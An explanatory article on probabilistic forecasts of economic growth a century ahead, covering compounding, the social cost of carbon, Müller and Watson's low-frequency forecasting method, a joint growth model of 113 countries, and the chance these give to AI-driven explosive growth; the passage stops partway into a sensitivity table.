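# Probabilistic forecasts of economic growth a century ahead, and the chance they give to explosive growth

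## What a century-long growth forecast is and why economists make them

A long-run growth forecast estimates an economy's average growth rate over many decades or even centuries. Such forecasts used to give a single figure or a few alternatives. Since the 2010s, some economists have attached probabilities to the whole range of outcomes over the next hundred years and more. They do this mostly to inform climate policy, because the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide depends partly on how rich the world will be when the harm occurs. These forecasts use statistical models of past growth, surveys of economists, or both.

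### Growth rates and compounding

Most of these forecasts concern GDP per capita, a rough measure of average income. It is the inflation-adjusted value of a country's yearly output divided by its population. The average growth rate over a period is the constant yearly rate that would produce the total change. If GDP per capita starts at Y₀ and reaches Y after T years, the average rate is (Y/Y₀)^(1/T) − 1.

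Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate turn into large differences in income. At 1.9% a year, income multiplies between six and seven times in a century. At 1% it multiplies about 2.7 times, and at 3% about 19 times. A forecaster who cannot choose between 1% and 3% therefore has estimates of income at the end of the century that differ by a factor of seven.

The 1.9% figure is the average annual growth in income per person from 1900 to 2017 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) puts that income at $4,600 in 1900 and $41,500 in 2017, a ninefold rise. The median growth rate across all 113 countries in the paper's data was 2.1%. Individual countries grew much faster or slower than these rates for decades at a time, and an average rate doesn't show when the growth happened.

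### Distributions, intervals and tails

A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to the possible growth rates and accounts for two kinds of uncertainty. Chance events will push growth up or down even if the forecaster has the right model. The forecaster also does not know the model's parameters, such as the underlying average growth rate, and can estimate them only roughly from a few decades of data. An error about the underlying average persists even over a century, when good and bad years largely cancel out.

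A percentile is the value that growth has a given chance of falling below, so growth has a 5% chance of falling below the 5th percentile. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, and a 90% interval usually runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The tails are the parts of the distribution far from its middle, where growth is very low or very high.

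*Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, includes a worked example. From the record of world growth between 1950 and 2010, the report's committee estimated that income per person would grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a 90% prediction interval of 0.6% to 3.6%. Income per person in 2100 would be 1.7 times its 2010 level at the bottom of that range and 24 times at the top. When the committee used data for 25 countries going back to 1870, the mean fell to 1.4% and the interval became −0.4% to 2.8%, which includes the possibility that people would be poorer in 2100 than in 2010. The longer record holds more evidence about slow swings in growth, but its early figures are less reliable and it covers less of the world. The committee did not say which record was the better guide.

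Even a correct interval doesn't show how the probability outside it is distributed. In the first version of the example, there is about a 5% chance that growth exceeds 3.6%. Nearly all of that probability might lie between 3.6% and 5% growth, or some of it might lie at 10% or beyond. Judging the chance of extreme growth therefore requires looking at the tail itself.

Unlike a probabilistic forecast, a scenario describes one internally consistent future under certain assumptions, with no estimate of how likely that future is. Researchers can use five scenarios to compare how a policy would fare in five different worlds, but they can't calculate an expected value without assigning each scenario a weight. Climate researchers make heavy use of a set of scenarios called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that the pathways'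 developers warned against interpreting them probabilistically.

A large set of scenarios is not a probability distribution either. The National Academies looked at 263 baseline scenarios that the UN's climate panel had gathered for its 2014 report. Growth rates ran from 1.1% to 2.5% a year, with only one scenario below 1.2% and two above 2.4%. The historical record supports a much wider range. Each modeller had submitted something close to a best guess, and the range of best guesses tends to be narrower than the uncertainty around any one of them.

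### Why climate economics needs the whole distribution

The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, economists run a combined model of the economy and the climate twice, the second time with a small extra pulse of emissions. They take the difference in damages between the two runs for each year, convert it into today's money, add up the results and divide by the size of the pulse. According to Rennert and colleagues, the total has to include damages two to three hundred years ahead because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long.

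Economic growth enters this calculation more than once. A richer world tends to emit more, at least until technology or policy breaks the link. It also has more to lose, since many damages scale with the size of the economy, and richer people will pay more to avoid a given risk of death. Growth can also set the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future harm. A standard formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, is

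r = ρ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is the future, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

With ρ = 1% and η = 1, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts for $138 today if growth is 1% (a discount rate of 2%) and $20 if growth is 3% (a discount rate of 4%). Someone who thinks the two growth rates equally likely should use the average, $79. Using only the middle growth rate of 2% gives $52, which is about a third too low even if 2% is the right best guess for growth.

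The example holds the damage fixed. If damage rises in proportion to income, faster growth increases the damage but also reduces its value in today's money, and with η = 1 the two effects roughly cancel. When η is above 1, the discounting has the larger effect and slow-growth futures make up most of the sum, while fast-growth futures do so when η is below 1. Most climate economists have used values between 0.5 and 3, so it isn't safe to ignore either very slow or very fast growth.

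### The five scenarios of 2010

US agencies began regularly putting a price on carbon emissions in 2008, after a federal appeals court sent back a fuel-economy rule that had given no value to reducing them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) describes how a working group from several agencies produced a common set of estimates in 2010. The group took its growth, population and emissions figures from five scenarios in a model comparison run by Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum. Four were named after the models that produced them and assumed little or no new climate policy. The fifth averaged the same four models' results for a world that holds greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million.

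The group's technical document, archived by the EPA (2010), lists GDP and population for each scenario. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from those figures.

| Scenario | CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tons a year) | World GDP in 2100 (trillion 2005 dollars) | Population in 2100 (billions) | Average growth of GDP per capita, 2000–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGE | 60.1 | 396.6 | 9.1 | 1.9% |
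| MERGE Optimistic | 117.9 | 268.0 | 9.7 | 1.5% |
| MESSAGE | 42.7 | 334.9 | 10.4 | 1.7% |
| MiniCAM | 80.5 | 369.5 | 8.7 | 2.0% |
| 550 ppm average | 12.8 | 337.9 | 9.1 | 1.8% |

Emissions differ ninefold across the scenarios in the table, but income per person in 2100 is only about 1.6 times as high in the richest scenario as in the poorest. In the National Academies' example, the top of the 90% interval is 14 times the bottom.

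Even this narrow spread affected estimates of the social cost of emissions. With a 3% discount rate, the climate-economy model DICE gave a social cost of about $36 a ton for emissions in 2010 under IMAGE, the scenario with the largest economy, and $22 under MERGE Optimistic, the one with the smallest. The cost was lower under MERGE Optimistic even though that scenario had nearly twice the emissions by 2100.

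The scenarios stopped in 2100 but the calculation ran to 2300. The working group assumed that after 2100 growth in income per person would decline in a straight line to zero in 2300, and population growth to zero in 2200. Its members considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but gave up, citing a "dearth of information on the likelihood" of different economic futures. The group instead averaged across the scenarios with equal weights, which amounts to a claim that the five futures are equally likely. It also used constant discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%, so the discount rate did not vary with growth.

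### What the National Academies advised

In 2015 the working group asked the National Academies to review its methods. The review committee reported in January 2017 that the group's five scenarios did not cover the full range of uncertainty about growth, and that the group had not justified weighting them equally or assuming that growth would decline to zero.

The National Academies recommended replacing them with a probability distribution for the average growth rate of world GDP per capita, estimated from historical data with an "appropriate statistical technique". A few growth rates would then represent the whole distribution. The committee's example, which covers 2010 to 2300, divides the distribution into three equally likely parts with average rates of 1.0%, 2.2% and 3.3%. Three values are easy to explain and to combine with projections of population and emissions, but they reduce the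 top third of the distribution, including the upper tail, to a single rate of 3.3%.

The other half of the advice was expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from specialists. Purely historical methods cannot detect changes that play out over periods longer than the record, and they assume that the process behind past growth will continue. The committee thought this a very strong assumption for a forecast several times as long as the data behind it, and saw expert judgement as the only practical way to relax it. Specialists were therefore to examine the statistical distribution and propose changes, particularly for the period after 2100. The committee mentioned ageing populations and limited resources as reasons why past growth might be a poor guide, and both are usually reasons to expect slower growth.

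Economists took up the advice quickly. Müller and colleagues built their model of 113 countries partly in response to it. The research institute Resources for the Future then combined that model with an expert survey to make the RFF-SPs, a set of projections to 2300 that the EPA adopted in 2023. But in January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group (Zhang, 2025), and the White House later told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where their statutes plainly require it (*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy*, 2025). The growth distributions remain the most careful attempts to put probabilities on the economy of the next century, and people now consult them about the chance of explosive growth, which was not their makers' main concern.

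### Explosive growth

One question for a century-long forecast is whether growth might become many times faster than it has ever been. Explosive growth here means world output growing by more than 30% a year, the rate considered in Davidson (2021), *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, it would double every two to three years. To illustrate a tenfold increase in pace, Davidson uses electrification, which took about seventy years in Britain and the United States and would have taken seven. The usual argument that explosive growth could happen is that AI might replace human workers in most jobs, including research.

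This definition refers to total output, while the distributions mostly describe output per person. The difference is small when growth is this fast. The National Academies cite a central projection in which world population grows by 0.18% a year to 2100, so nearly all of a 30% growth rate would have to come from output per person.

Timing matters more. Growth of 30% a year for a full century would multiply output about 250 billion times, so the realistic case is a shorter burst. If output grew by 2% a year for ninety years and then by 30% a year for ten, the average over the century would be 4.5%. If the burst lasted twenty years instead of ten, the average would be 7.1%. In a forecast of century-long averages, a late explosion would therefore appear as a rate well below 30%, but still far above anything rich countries have sustained. Income per person in those countries has grown by about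 2% a year for more than a century, and the forecasters started from records like these.

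## Forecasting from the history of a single series

A hundred years of data contain only two non-overlapping 50-year periods and four 25-year periods, so they give very little evidence of how much average growth varies from one half-century to the next, even if the data are quarterly. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, set out a method for this situation that uses only the past values of the series. They first circulated it in 2013. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus later used it alongside a survey of experts, and Müller and colleagues extended the approach to many countries at once.

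### Compressing the record into a few averages

The method starts by discarding most of the data. Müller and Watson's main growth series is the quarterly growth rate of US GDP per capita from 1947 to 2014, about 270 figures. They keep its plain average and 12 weighted averages:

X_j = (1/T) Σ √2 cos(jπ(t − ½)/T) x_t, for j = 1 to 12

where x_t is growth in quarter t, T is the number of quarters and the sum runs over all of them. For j = 1 the weights slide from positive at the start of the record to negative at the end, so X₁ compares early growth with late growth. For j = 2 they are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. Higher values of j give faster waves. The slowest wave would take about 136 years to complete a cycle, and the fastest takes about 11. The weights barely change within a year or two, so a recession followed by a quick recovery almost cancels out.

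The 12 averages capture low-frequency variation, the slow movements that remain after business cycles are averaged out. Which movements count as slow depends on the length of the record. In *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series*, Müller and Watson (2020) count decade-to-decade changes as low-frequency in 70 years of data, and year-to-year changes as low-frequency in ten years of daily data.

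Discarding the fast movements in a series makes a long-run forecast only slightly less precise. Müller and Watson calculate that, with 60 years of data, the uncertainty of a 30-year forecast depends almost entirely on cycles longer than ten years. Keeping 24 averages instead of 12 would shorten their intervals by about 8%. But it would also make the forecast depend more on the business cycle, and how fast an economy recovers from a recession is usually a poor guide to its growth over the next fifty years.

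Compression also produces variables that are approximately normal. Quarterly growth rates need not be normal themselves, but each weighted average combines hundreds of them, so the central limit theorem applies as long as no single shock dominates. Average growth over the next h years, which the forecaster wants to predict, is approximately normal for the same reason. A rare catastrophe could break the approximation, but only if it were large enough to move an average over several decades. The forecast then becomes the textbook problem of predicting one normal variable from 12 others that are correlated with it. The hard part is that the correlations depend on how long changes in growth last, which economists call persistence.

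### How persistence sets the width

Suppose that growth varies around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of σ, and that each year is independent of the last. Lunsford and West (2024), in *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that the forecast error for average growth over h years, after T years of data, then has variance

σ²(1/h + 1/T).

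The σ²/h term comes from the variation between good and bad years. Its contribution to the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√h, so quadrupling the horizon halves it. The σ²/T term comes from estimating the mean and is the same at every horizon.

If shocks fade slowly, good and bad years come in runs and cancel less well. A simple version is

x_t − μ = ρ(x_{t−1} − μ) + e_t

where x_t is now growth in year t, μ is the mean, e_t is a fresh shock and ρ is the share of last year's deviation that survives into this year. At long horizons the variance is close to the fixed-mean formula with σ replaced by σ_e/(1 − ρ), where σ_e is the standard deviation of the fresh shocks. The error still shrinks with the square root of h eventually, but from a higher starting point.

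Now let the mean itself drift, moving up or down each year by a random step with standard deviation δ. The variance becomes

σ²/h + V + δ²(h + 1)(2h + 1)/(6h)

where V is the uncertainty about where the mean is today. The last term is approximately δ²h/3, so it grows with the horizon. Waiting longer no longer helps, because the mean has more time to wander.

The table below shows how much this matters for 68 years of data in which annual growth has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, the figure for US growth per person since 1947. In the middle column, half of any deviation from the mean survives to the next year. In the right-hand column, the mean drifts randomly by 0.2 points a year, which typically adds up to one point in 25 years. The entries are standard errors, and the outcome should fall within one standard error of the central forecast about two-thirds of the time.

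| Horizon | Fixed mean | Slowly fading shocks | Drifting mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.81 | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| 25 years | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| 75 years | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.25 |

With a central forecast of 2% a year, the two-thirds range for average growth over 75 years is 1.6% to 2.4% if the mean growth rate is fixed and 0.75% to 3.25% if it drifts. By the end of that period, income at the top of the range is 1.8 times income at the bottom if the mean is fixed, and more than six times if it drifts. But the two histories would look much alike, because a drift of 0.2 points a year is hard to see beneath yearly swings twelve times as large.

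Müller and Watson's basic model uses one number, d, to cover the range between a fixed mean and a random walk. Estimation error aside, the standard error is roughly proportional to h^(d − ½), where h is the horizon. At d = 0, growth varies around a fixed mean and the error shrinks with the square root of h. At d = ½, the error is the same at every horizon. At d = 1, growth is a random walk and the error increases with the square root of h. If d is negative, below-average growth tends to be followed by above-average growth, which pulls output back towards its old trend line.

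Any value of d from −0.4 to 0.2 fits the US record reasonably well. Values above 0.6 fit much worse, with a likelihood about one-twentieth of that at d = 0.

### Intervals that hold when persistence is unknown

One response is to average over the possible values of d. Müller and Watson start with equal weight on every d from −0.4 to 1, then shift weight towards the values that best account for the 12 averages. For each d, the forecast has a Student-t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, which has somewhat fatter tails than a normal distribution because the forecaster has to estimate the volatility of growth from 12 numbers. The weighted mixture of these distributions is the Bayesian predictive distribution.

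A 67% interval from this mixture contains the outcome 67% of the time on average across the values of d. For a particular d it may do worse. Real economies may also behave in ways that no value of d captures, so Müller and Watson add two more parameters. They describe growth by its spectrum, which gives the amount of variation at each frequency ω, with slow cycles near zero. At the slow end the spectrum is proportional to

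(1/(ω² + c²))^d + b².

A positive c makes shocks eventually die out, and b adds short-lived noise to the slow component. The three cases above all belong to this family. When the forecast period is half as long as the record, the Bayesian 67% interval contains the outcome only 54% of the time under the least favourable member of the family, and the 90% interval 81%.

Müller and Watson therefore widen the intervals until they reach the stated probability for every member of the family. They look for the intervals that are shortest on average but still contain the Bayesian ones. Without this condition, the procedure can produce unreasonably short or even empty intervals for some data. They find the intervals by searching for the mixture of processes that makes the guarantee hardest to meet. That mixture mostly contains processes with plenty of short-lived noise and a small drift in the mean,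 like the right-hand column of the table. The noise makes the drift hard to detect in the record, but the drift matters more over a long horizon.

### The intervals for US growth

The next table gives Müller and Watson's intervals for average annual growth in US GDP per capita from 2014 onwards, in percent. The robust intervals are the widened ones. The last two columns show the Bayesian intervals based on annual data going back to 1901.

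| Horizon | 67% Bayesian | 67% robust | 90% Bayesian | 90% robust | 67%, data from 1901 | 90%, data from 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 to 3.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 4.5 | −1.4 to 6.2 |
| 25 years | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.2 to 2.6 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 | 0.9 to 3.4 | −0.1 to 4.3 |
| 50 years | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 2.4 | 0.8 to 2.8 | −0.6 to 2.9 | 1.2 to 2.9 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
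| 75 years | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.5 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 2.7 | −0.9 to 3.2 | 1.4 to 2.7 | 0.7 to 3.3 |

The Bayesian intervals narrow as the horizon lengthens, because the US record looks more like growth around a fixed mean than like a random walk. At 75 years the 67% interval implies income per person of three to six times its 2014 level. The robust 90% interval runs from about half that level to about eleven times it.

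Almost all the widening is on the low side, so requiring a guarantee across many processes adds little room for fast growth. US growth was slow in the decade before 2014, and if growth is persistent, the slowness could last. If the record had ended in a boom, the extra width would presumably have appeared at the top.

The choice of 12 averages also makes some difference. The Bayesian 67% interval at 25 years is 1.3–2.6% with 12 averages, 0.6–2.3% with six, and 1.5–2.6% with 24.

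The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, used a different method to forecast growth over the 75 years from 2004. Its 80% interval roughly matches the 1.3% to 2.5% that Müller and Watson's Bayesian method gives for the 75 years from 2014. Müller and Watson attribute the agreement to two mistakes by the Office that cancel out. It treated its estimated parameters as exact, which made its interval too narrow, and its model left out any tendency for growth to make up for past shortfalls, which made the interval too wide.

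### Testing the method on past data

Nobody can yet compare a 75-year forecast made in 2014 with the outcome, so Müller and Watson tried the method on daily financial data, using 260 days to forecast the next 130. Interest rates on three-month Treasury bills are highly persistent, and a nominal 67% interval calculated by ignoring this and assuming a fixed mean contained the later average only 11% of the time. The Bayesian interval contained it 53% of the time and the robust interval 65%.

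Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, ran a more direct test using GDP per capita for 17 countries from 1871 to 2020. They used the first 48 years to forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this. They tested the Bayesian version of the method with intervals that should contain 68% of outcomes. The median share of outcomes inside the intervals, across countries and sampling schemes, was 71% at 10 years, 65% at 25 years and 45% at 50 years.

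They found that typically only about a quarter of a deviation in GDP growth persists into the next year, half as much as in the worked example above. But assuming a fixed mean did not make the 50-year forecasts reliable, and assuming a random walk made the intervals far too wide, so that they contained practically every outcome. None of the six models in the study was well calibrated at 50 years, either for GDP or for the nine other kinds of series. For the more stable series combined, which include GDP, inflation and money growth, 42% of outcomes at 50 years fell in the top fifth of the Bayesian forecast distribution.

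The 50-year result is weak evidence, though. There are 53 such forecasts for each country, but they overlap so much that they amount to only about two independent ones. The countries' results are also related, because they went through the same wars and postwar boom. The result is a reason to distrust the method at long horizons, but it doesn't show how wide the intervals should have been.

The 2026 published version of Lunsford and West's study again finds the method reasonably well calibrated for stable series at 10 and 25 years. A forecast for the whole century extends well beyond those horizons. The tails of the forecast are even less well tested. Lunsford and West concentrated on 68% intervals because even 150 years of data contain too few extreme outcomes to test a 90% or 95% interval. The probability that the method gives to very fast growth over a century therefore comes mostly from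 the assumed shape of the distribution.

### When the process itself changes

The method can handle some changes in average growth. Müller and Watson simulated an economy whose mean growth rate jumps up or down about once a decade, with jumps modelled on the swings in postwar US productivity growth. The Bayesian 67% interval contained the outcome 58% of the time, and the robust one 67%. The method can handle these jumps because they are part of a stable pattern and the record already contains examples of them. It is not reliable for a single break unlike anything in the record. Müller and Watson write that breaks of arbitrary size after the sample ends "can undermine any attempt at prediction".

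Their example is a hypothetical forecast from 1946. From 1901 to 1946, US GDP per capita grew by 1.86% a year on average, with a long-run standard deviation of 8.54 points because of the Depression and two world wars. For the next 46 years, the fixed-mean formula gives a standard error of 8.54 × √(1/46 + 1/46), or 1.78. Multiplying by 1.02, the Student-t value for a 67% interval, gives a range of 0.1% to 3.7%. But the economy became much steadier after the war, and the long-run standard deviation fell to 2.6 points. A forecaster who had known this would have given a range of 1.3% to 2.4%. Actual growth was 2.1%, which is inside both ranges.

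The 1946 forecaster was lucky that a calm period followed a turbulent one, so the interval was merely too wide. Most of the intervals in the table are based on the calm period after 1947, and they will be too narrow if turbulence follows.

Müller and Watson also assume that the growth rate has no built-in trend. It may drift, but a rise is no more likely in advance than a fall, and nothing in the model makes faster growth cause further acceleration. The assumption is reasonable for the United States since 1947, but it would have failed badly before the Industrial Revolution. Incomes had barely risen for centuries, so the method would have given a narrow forecast interval for growth, close to zero.

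## A joint model of growth in 113 countries

A forecast based only on a country's own record tends to extend its recent trend. South Korea has grown very fast for decades, and a forecast from Korean data alone puts its income per person a hundred years from now at more than six times the US level. The Central African Republic has been getting poorer, and the same method predicts that it will keep getting poorer. Müller and colleagues made both forecasts to compare with their joint model of 113 countries, in which each country's forecast also draws on the history of the other 112.

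The model circulated as a working paper in 2019. The published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), covers the same countries and years, 1900 to 2017, and reaches the same main conclusions. Pooling the countries gives narrower forecast intervals than modeling them separately, but growth over the next century remains very uncertain.

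### What the record looks like

The working paper uses 113 countries, each with at least 50 years of data and at least three million people in 2017. Together they account for 96% of world output. Only 36 to 52 of them have figures for any given year before 1950, and all 113 do only from 1960. Ukraine is the largest country that Müller and colleagues left out for lack of data.

The model works with the logarithm of income per person. On this scale, steady growth is a straight line, and a given gap between two countries means the same ratio of incomes however rich they are. Like the single-series method, the model first discards fast movements. For a country with a complete record, fitting a constant, a straight-line trend and 15 slow waves reduces 118 annual figures to 17 numbers. These capture only low-frequency variation, or movements lasting longer than about 15 years.

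Countries' incomes have mostly risen together. The average correlation between two countries' slow movements in income is 0.58. But the pace of this shared growth has varied. Income per person in the OECD grew by 1.2% a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.0% from 1931 to 1960, 2.9% from 1961 to 1990 and 1.4% from 1991 to 2017.

The gap between rich and poor countries widened between the 1950s and about 1990 and has been roughly stable since. Individual countries seldom change places. Of those in the poorest quarter in 1960–1988, 79% were still there in 1989–2017, and the rest had moved up only to the next quarter. If countries kept moving between quarters at these rates, a country that started in the poorest quarter would have a more than 75% chance of being in the poorer half after 280 years.

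### The equations

The model splits the log income of country i in year t into two parts:

y_{i,t} = f_t + c_{i,t}

The first part, f_t, is the global factor, the common growth path of the rich economies. The second, c_{i,t}, is the country's position relative to that path. If c is −0.69, the country has half the income of the global factor, because e^(−0.69) is about one-half. For the years up to 2017, Müller and colleagues tie the factor closely to average income in the OECD. After that it follows its own equation:

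f_t − f_{t−1} = m_t + a_t

Here a_t stands for short-lived shocks, and m_t is the local growth rate, the slowly changing average rate at which the factor is growing at the time. The local growth rate follows

m_t = μ + ρ(m_{t−1} − μ) + e_t

where μ is the average growth rate over the very long run, e_t is a small fresh shock and ρ is the share of last year's deviation from μ that survives into this year. The value of ρ is very close to 1. At 0.993, a deviation has a half-life of 100 years, meaning that half of it remains after a century.

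Growth can therefore stay above or below its long-run average for generations, but it eventually returns, unlike the drifting mean in the single-series example. The local growth rate varies around μ with a stable long-run standard deviation, σ_m. If σ_m is 1, the local rate is typically about one percentage point from its long-run average.

The country's position has its own equation:

c_{i,t} = μ_c + λ_i g_{j,t} + u_{i,t}

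The constant μ_c is the same for every country. The factor g_{j,t} is shared by all countries in group j, λ_i measures how strongly country i moves with its group, and u_{i,t} is specific to country i. Groups can also belong to larger groups, which have their own shared factors.

Both g and u slowly return to zero, so every country's expected income eventually approaches the same level relative to the global factor. The median estimate of μ_c is −0.63, which puts this level at about 53% of average OECD income. Countries below that level should grow faster than the factor, and countries above it, such as the United States and Singapore, should grow more slowly.

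This convergence can be very slow. The median half-life of a country's deviation from the common level is 233 years, with 413 for the United States and 70 for Liberia. At the median, roughly a quarter of the gap closes in a century, which would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to the growth of a country with a tenth of the income it is heading for. Convergence with a half-life of 400 years or more would be hard to see in a century of data, so the model can fit countries that appear to be stuck.

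The model also assumes that the overall spread of incomes across countries stays constant, which matches the record since 1990. Poor countries tend to catch up and rich ones to slip back, but new shocks push countries apart at the same rate. If poor countries as a group began to close the gap permanently, the model would not capture it.

### Groups of countries

The model allows for 25 groups and ten larger groupings. Müller and colleagues did not assign countries to these, and the estimation uses no information about geography or history, but the resulting clusters are recognisable. One consists of Asian countries that grew rapidly between 1960 and 1990, and another of Asian countries that took off later, along with Panama. Others contain the former Soviet bloc, countries with Anglo-Saxon origins, ten European countries, and 45 low- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa and Latin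 America. Another 24 countries have no strong link to any other country.

These links affect the forecast for the world. If every country's deviations from the global factor were independent, they would mostly cancel out in the world average, but a shock shared by a large group of countries cancels less. France and the Netherlands have the most closely linked positions, with a correlation of 0.90 between changes over 50 years. But the average correlation between two countries' positions is only 0.08, so most of the country-specific uncertainty does cancel.

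### How the estimation pools information

The model has more than 800 parameters, but each country has at most 17 data points, and most have fewer because their records start around 1950. Müller and colleagues therefore use Bayesian estimation. They give each parameter a prior, a probability distribution that expresses which values are plausible before looking at the data, and then update it with the data to get the posterior. The choice of prior hardly matters where the data contain a lot of information, but the posterior is largely the same as the prior where they contain little.

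Müller and colleagues chose flat priors, which favour no value over another, for the long-run growth rate μ and the common level μ_c. For parameters that differ between countries, such as the half-lives, they assumed that all countries' values come from a common distribution and estimated its shape along with the other parameters. A country with a short or erratic record therefore gets a half-life close to those of other countries, unless its own data clearly support a different value. The prior median for the half-lives was about 290 years. The posterior median is 233 years, and the individual estimates differ a great deal, so the data contained information about convergence.

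To make a forecast, the computer draws a full set of parameters from the posterior, then draws a future for the global factor and for each country. Repeating this many times gives a joint predictive distribution for all 113 countries. Researchers can then combine the countries' forecasts while preserving the links between them, which they couldn't do with 113 separate forecasts.

### Forecasts for the next fifty and hundred years

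The next table gives the working paper's forecasts of average annual growth in GDP per capita after 2017, in percent. Except for the global factor, the figures are averages across countries, weighted by 2017 population. "Early Asian growers" are the Asian countries that grew rapidly between 1960 and 1990.

| | Median, 50 years | 67% interval, 50 years | Median, 100 years | 67% interval, 100 years |
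|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global factor | 1.86 | 0.92 to 2.70 | 1.87 | 0.92 to 2.72 |
| All 113 countries | 2.05 | 1.03 to 3.00 | 2.04 | 1.06 to 2.96 |
| OECD | 1.69 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 1.73 | 0.79 to 2.62 |
| Non-OECD | 2.13 | 1.05 to 3.11 | 2.10 | 1.11 to 3.04 |
| Early Asian growers | 1.47 | 0.17 to 2.67 | 1.62 | 0.53 to 2.64 |
| Former Soviet bloc | 1.80 | 0.49 to 3.11 | 1.82 | 0.72 to 2.86 |
| Other low- and middle-income | 2.43 | 1.37 to 3.45 | 2.38 | 1.38 to 3.28 |

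The median forecast for the world is growth of 2.0% a year for a century, which would multiply income per person more than seven times. The 67% interval runs from 1.1% to 3.0%, which would multiply it by roughly 3 to 19. The model gives about a one-in-six chance of growth above that range. Rennert and colleagues, who later trimmed the model's most extreme paths, note that no country in the historical data they used has averaged more than 3% a year over a hundred years. The model therefore gives a substantial probability to the world growing about as fast as any single country has over a century.

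For the United States, the 67% interval for growth over a hundred years is 0.7% to 2.6% a year. China's income in 2017 was close to the common level, so its median forecast is for growth at the same rate as the global factor, a sharp slowdown from recent decades. Singapore, the second-richest country in the data, has a median forecast of 1.4% a year. Liberia should catch up quickly, but its forecast is so uncertain that the 90% interval for 50 years ahead includes incomes below the level of the 1960s.

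The 67% intervals for individual countries narrow from an average width of 2.7 percentage points at 50 years to 2.2 points at 100. Müller and colleagues say this is because short-lived shocks average out faster than slow changes in the local growth rate build up. In the table, the global factor's interval is 1.8 points wide at both horizons, so for that factor the two effects almost exactly balance.

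The narrowing therefore comes mainly from uncertainty about each country's position relative to the global factor. A country can gain or lose ground, but the pull towards the common level limits how far it can move. With the typical half-life of 233 years and a typical long-run standard deviation of 1.1 log points, this uncertainty adds about 1.1 percentage points to the standard error of a country's growth rate over 50 years. Over 100 years it adds only about 0.7 points, because the possible change in position is less than twice as large but is spread over twice as many years.

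### Joint and single-country forecasts

Müller and colleagues also applied the same model to one country at a time, treating the data for all the others as missing. They obtained the forecasts for Korea and the Central African Republic this way. The single-country intervals are usually much wider than the joint ones, though the two forecasts are similar for some countries, such as Denmark and Ecuador. For many poor countries, the single-country 67% interval includes negative growth, which would mean a long period of stagnation or collapse.

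The joint model avoids predicting a Korea six times as rich as the United States because it assumes that no country can permanently pull ahead of the others or fall behind them. The data support slow convergence on average, but they cannot show that every gap will eventually close, particularly when many of the estimated half-lives are longer than the period the data cover.

Even with pooling, the joint model's 100-year interval is about twice as wide as Müller and Watson's Bayesian 67% interval for US growth over 75 years, which was 1.5% to 2.4%. The horizons and data differ, but most of the gap probably comes from how the two models treat persistence. Müller and Watson estimated the persistence of growth from the US record, which favoured values that imply a nearly fixed mean growth rate. The joint model assumes that the growth rate changes slowly over time, and the size of those changes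 depends mostly on the prior.

### The prior on the local growth rate

The hundred-year interval for world growth is only 0.1 points wider than the interval for the global factor. Nearly all the uncertainty about world growth therefore comes from the factor, and much of that uncertainty depends on σ_m, the typical size of swings in the local growth rate.

Müller and colleagues gave σ_m a triangular prior that runs from 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points and peaks at 1.05. They compared this with past growth. One standard deviation of 1.05 points on either side of the OECD's historical average of 1.9% gives a range of about 0.9% to 2.9%, which contains all the 25- to 30-year averages for the OECD and the United States since 1900. For the half-life of the swings, they made every value between 50 and 150 years about equally likely.

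Both posteriors are close to their priors. The prior for σ_m has about 90% of its probability between 0.4 and 1.7, and the posterior has 90% between 0.42 and 1.76. The median half-life fell from 100 years to 96.

The short-lived shocks to the global factor have a long-run standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so they add about 3.3/√30, or 0.6 points, of random variation to a 30-year average. The four OECD averages of 1.2%, 2.0%, 2.9% and 1.4% have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so most of their variation could have appeared even if the local growth rate had never moved. A constant rate of 1.9% lies within the model's 67% error band in every year since 1900. If the rate does move, its swings take a century to fade by half, so 118 years of data contain very few of them.

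Long swings also make it hard to estimate μ, the very long-run average growth rate. If most of the twentieth century was one long deviation from μ, the century's average growth rate is a poor estimate of it. The 67% interval for μ is 0.8% to 2.8%, slightly wider than the interval for average growth over the next hundred years.

To see how much their choice mattered, Müller and colleagues reran the model with the prior for σ_m scaled down by half and up by half. They also reran it keeping fewer or more of the slow waves, and using only data since 1950. The table gives the results for average growth over 100 years, in percent.

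| Version | Median σ_m after estimation | Global factor, median | Global factor, 67% interval | World, median | World, 67% interval |
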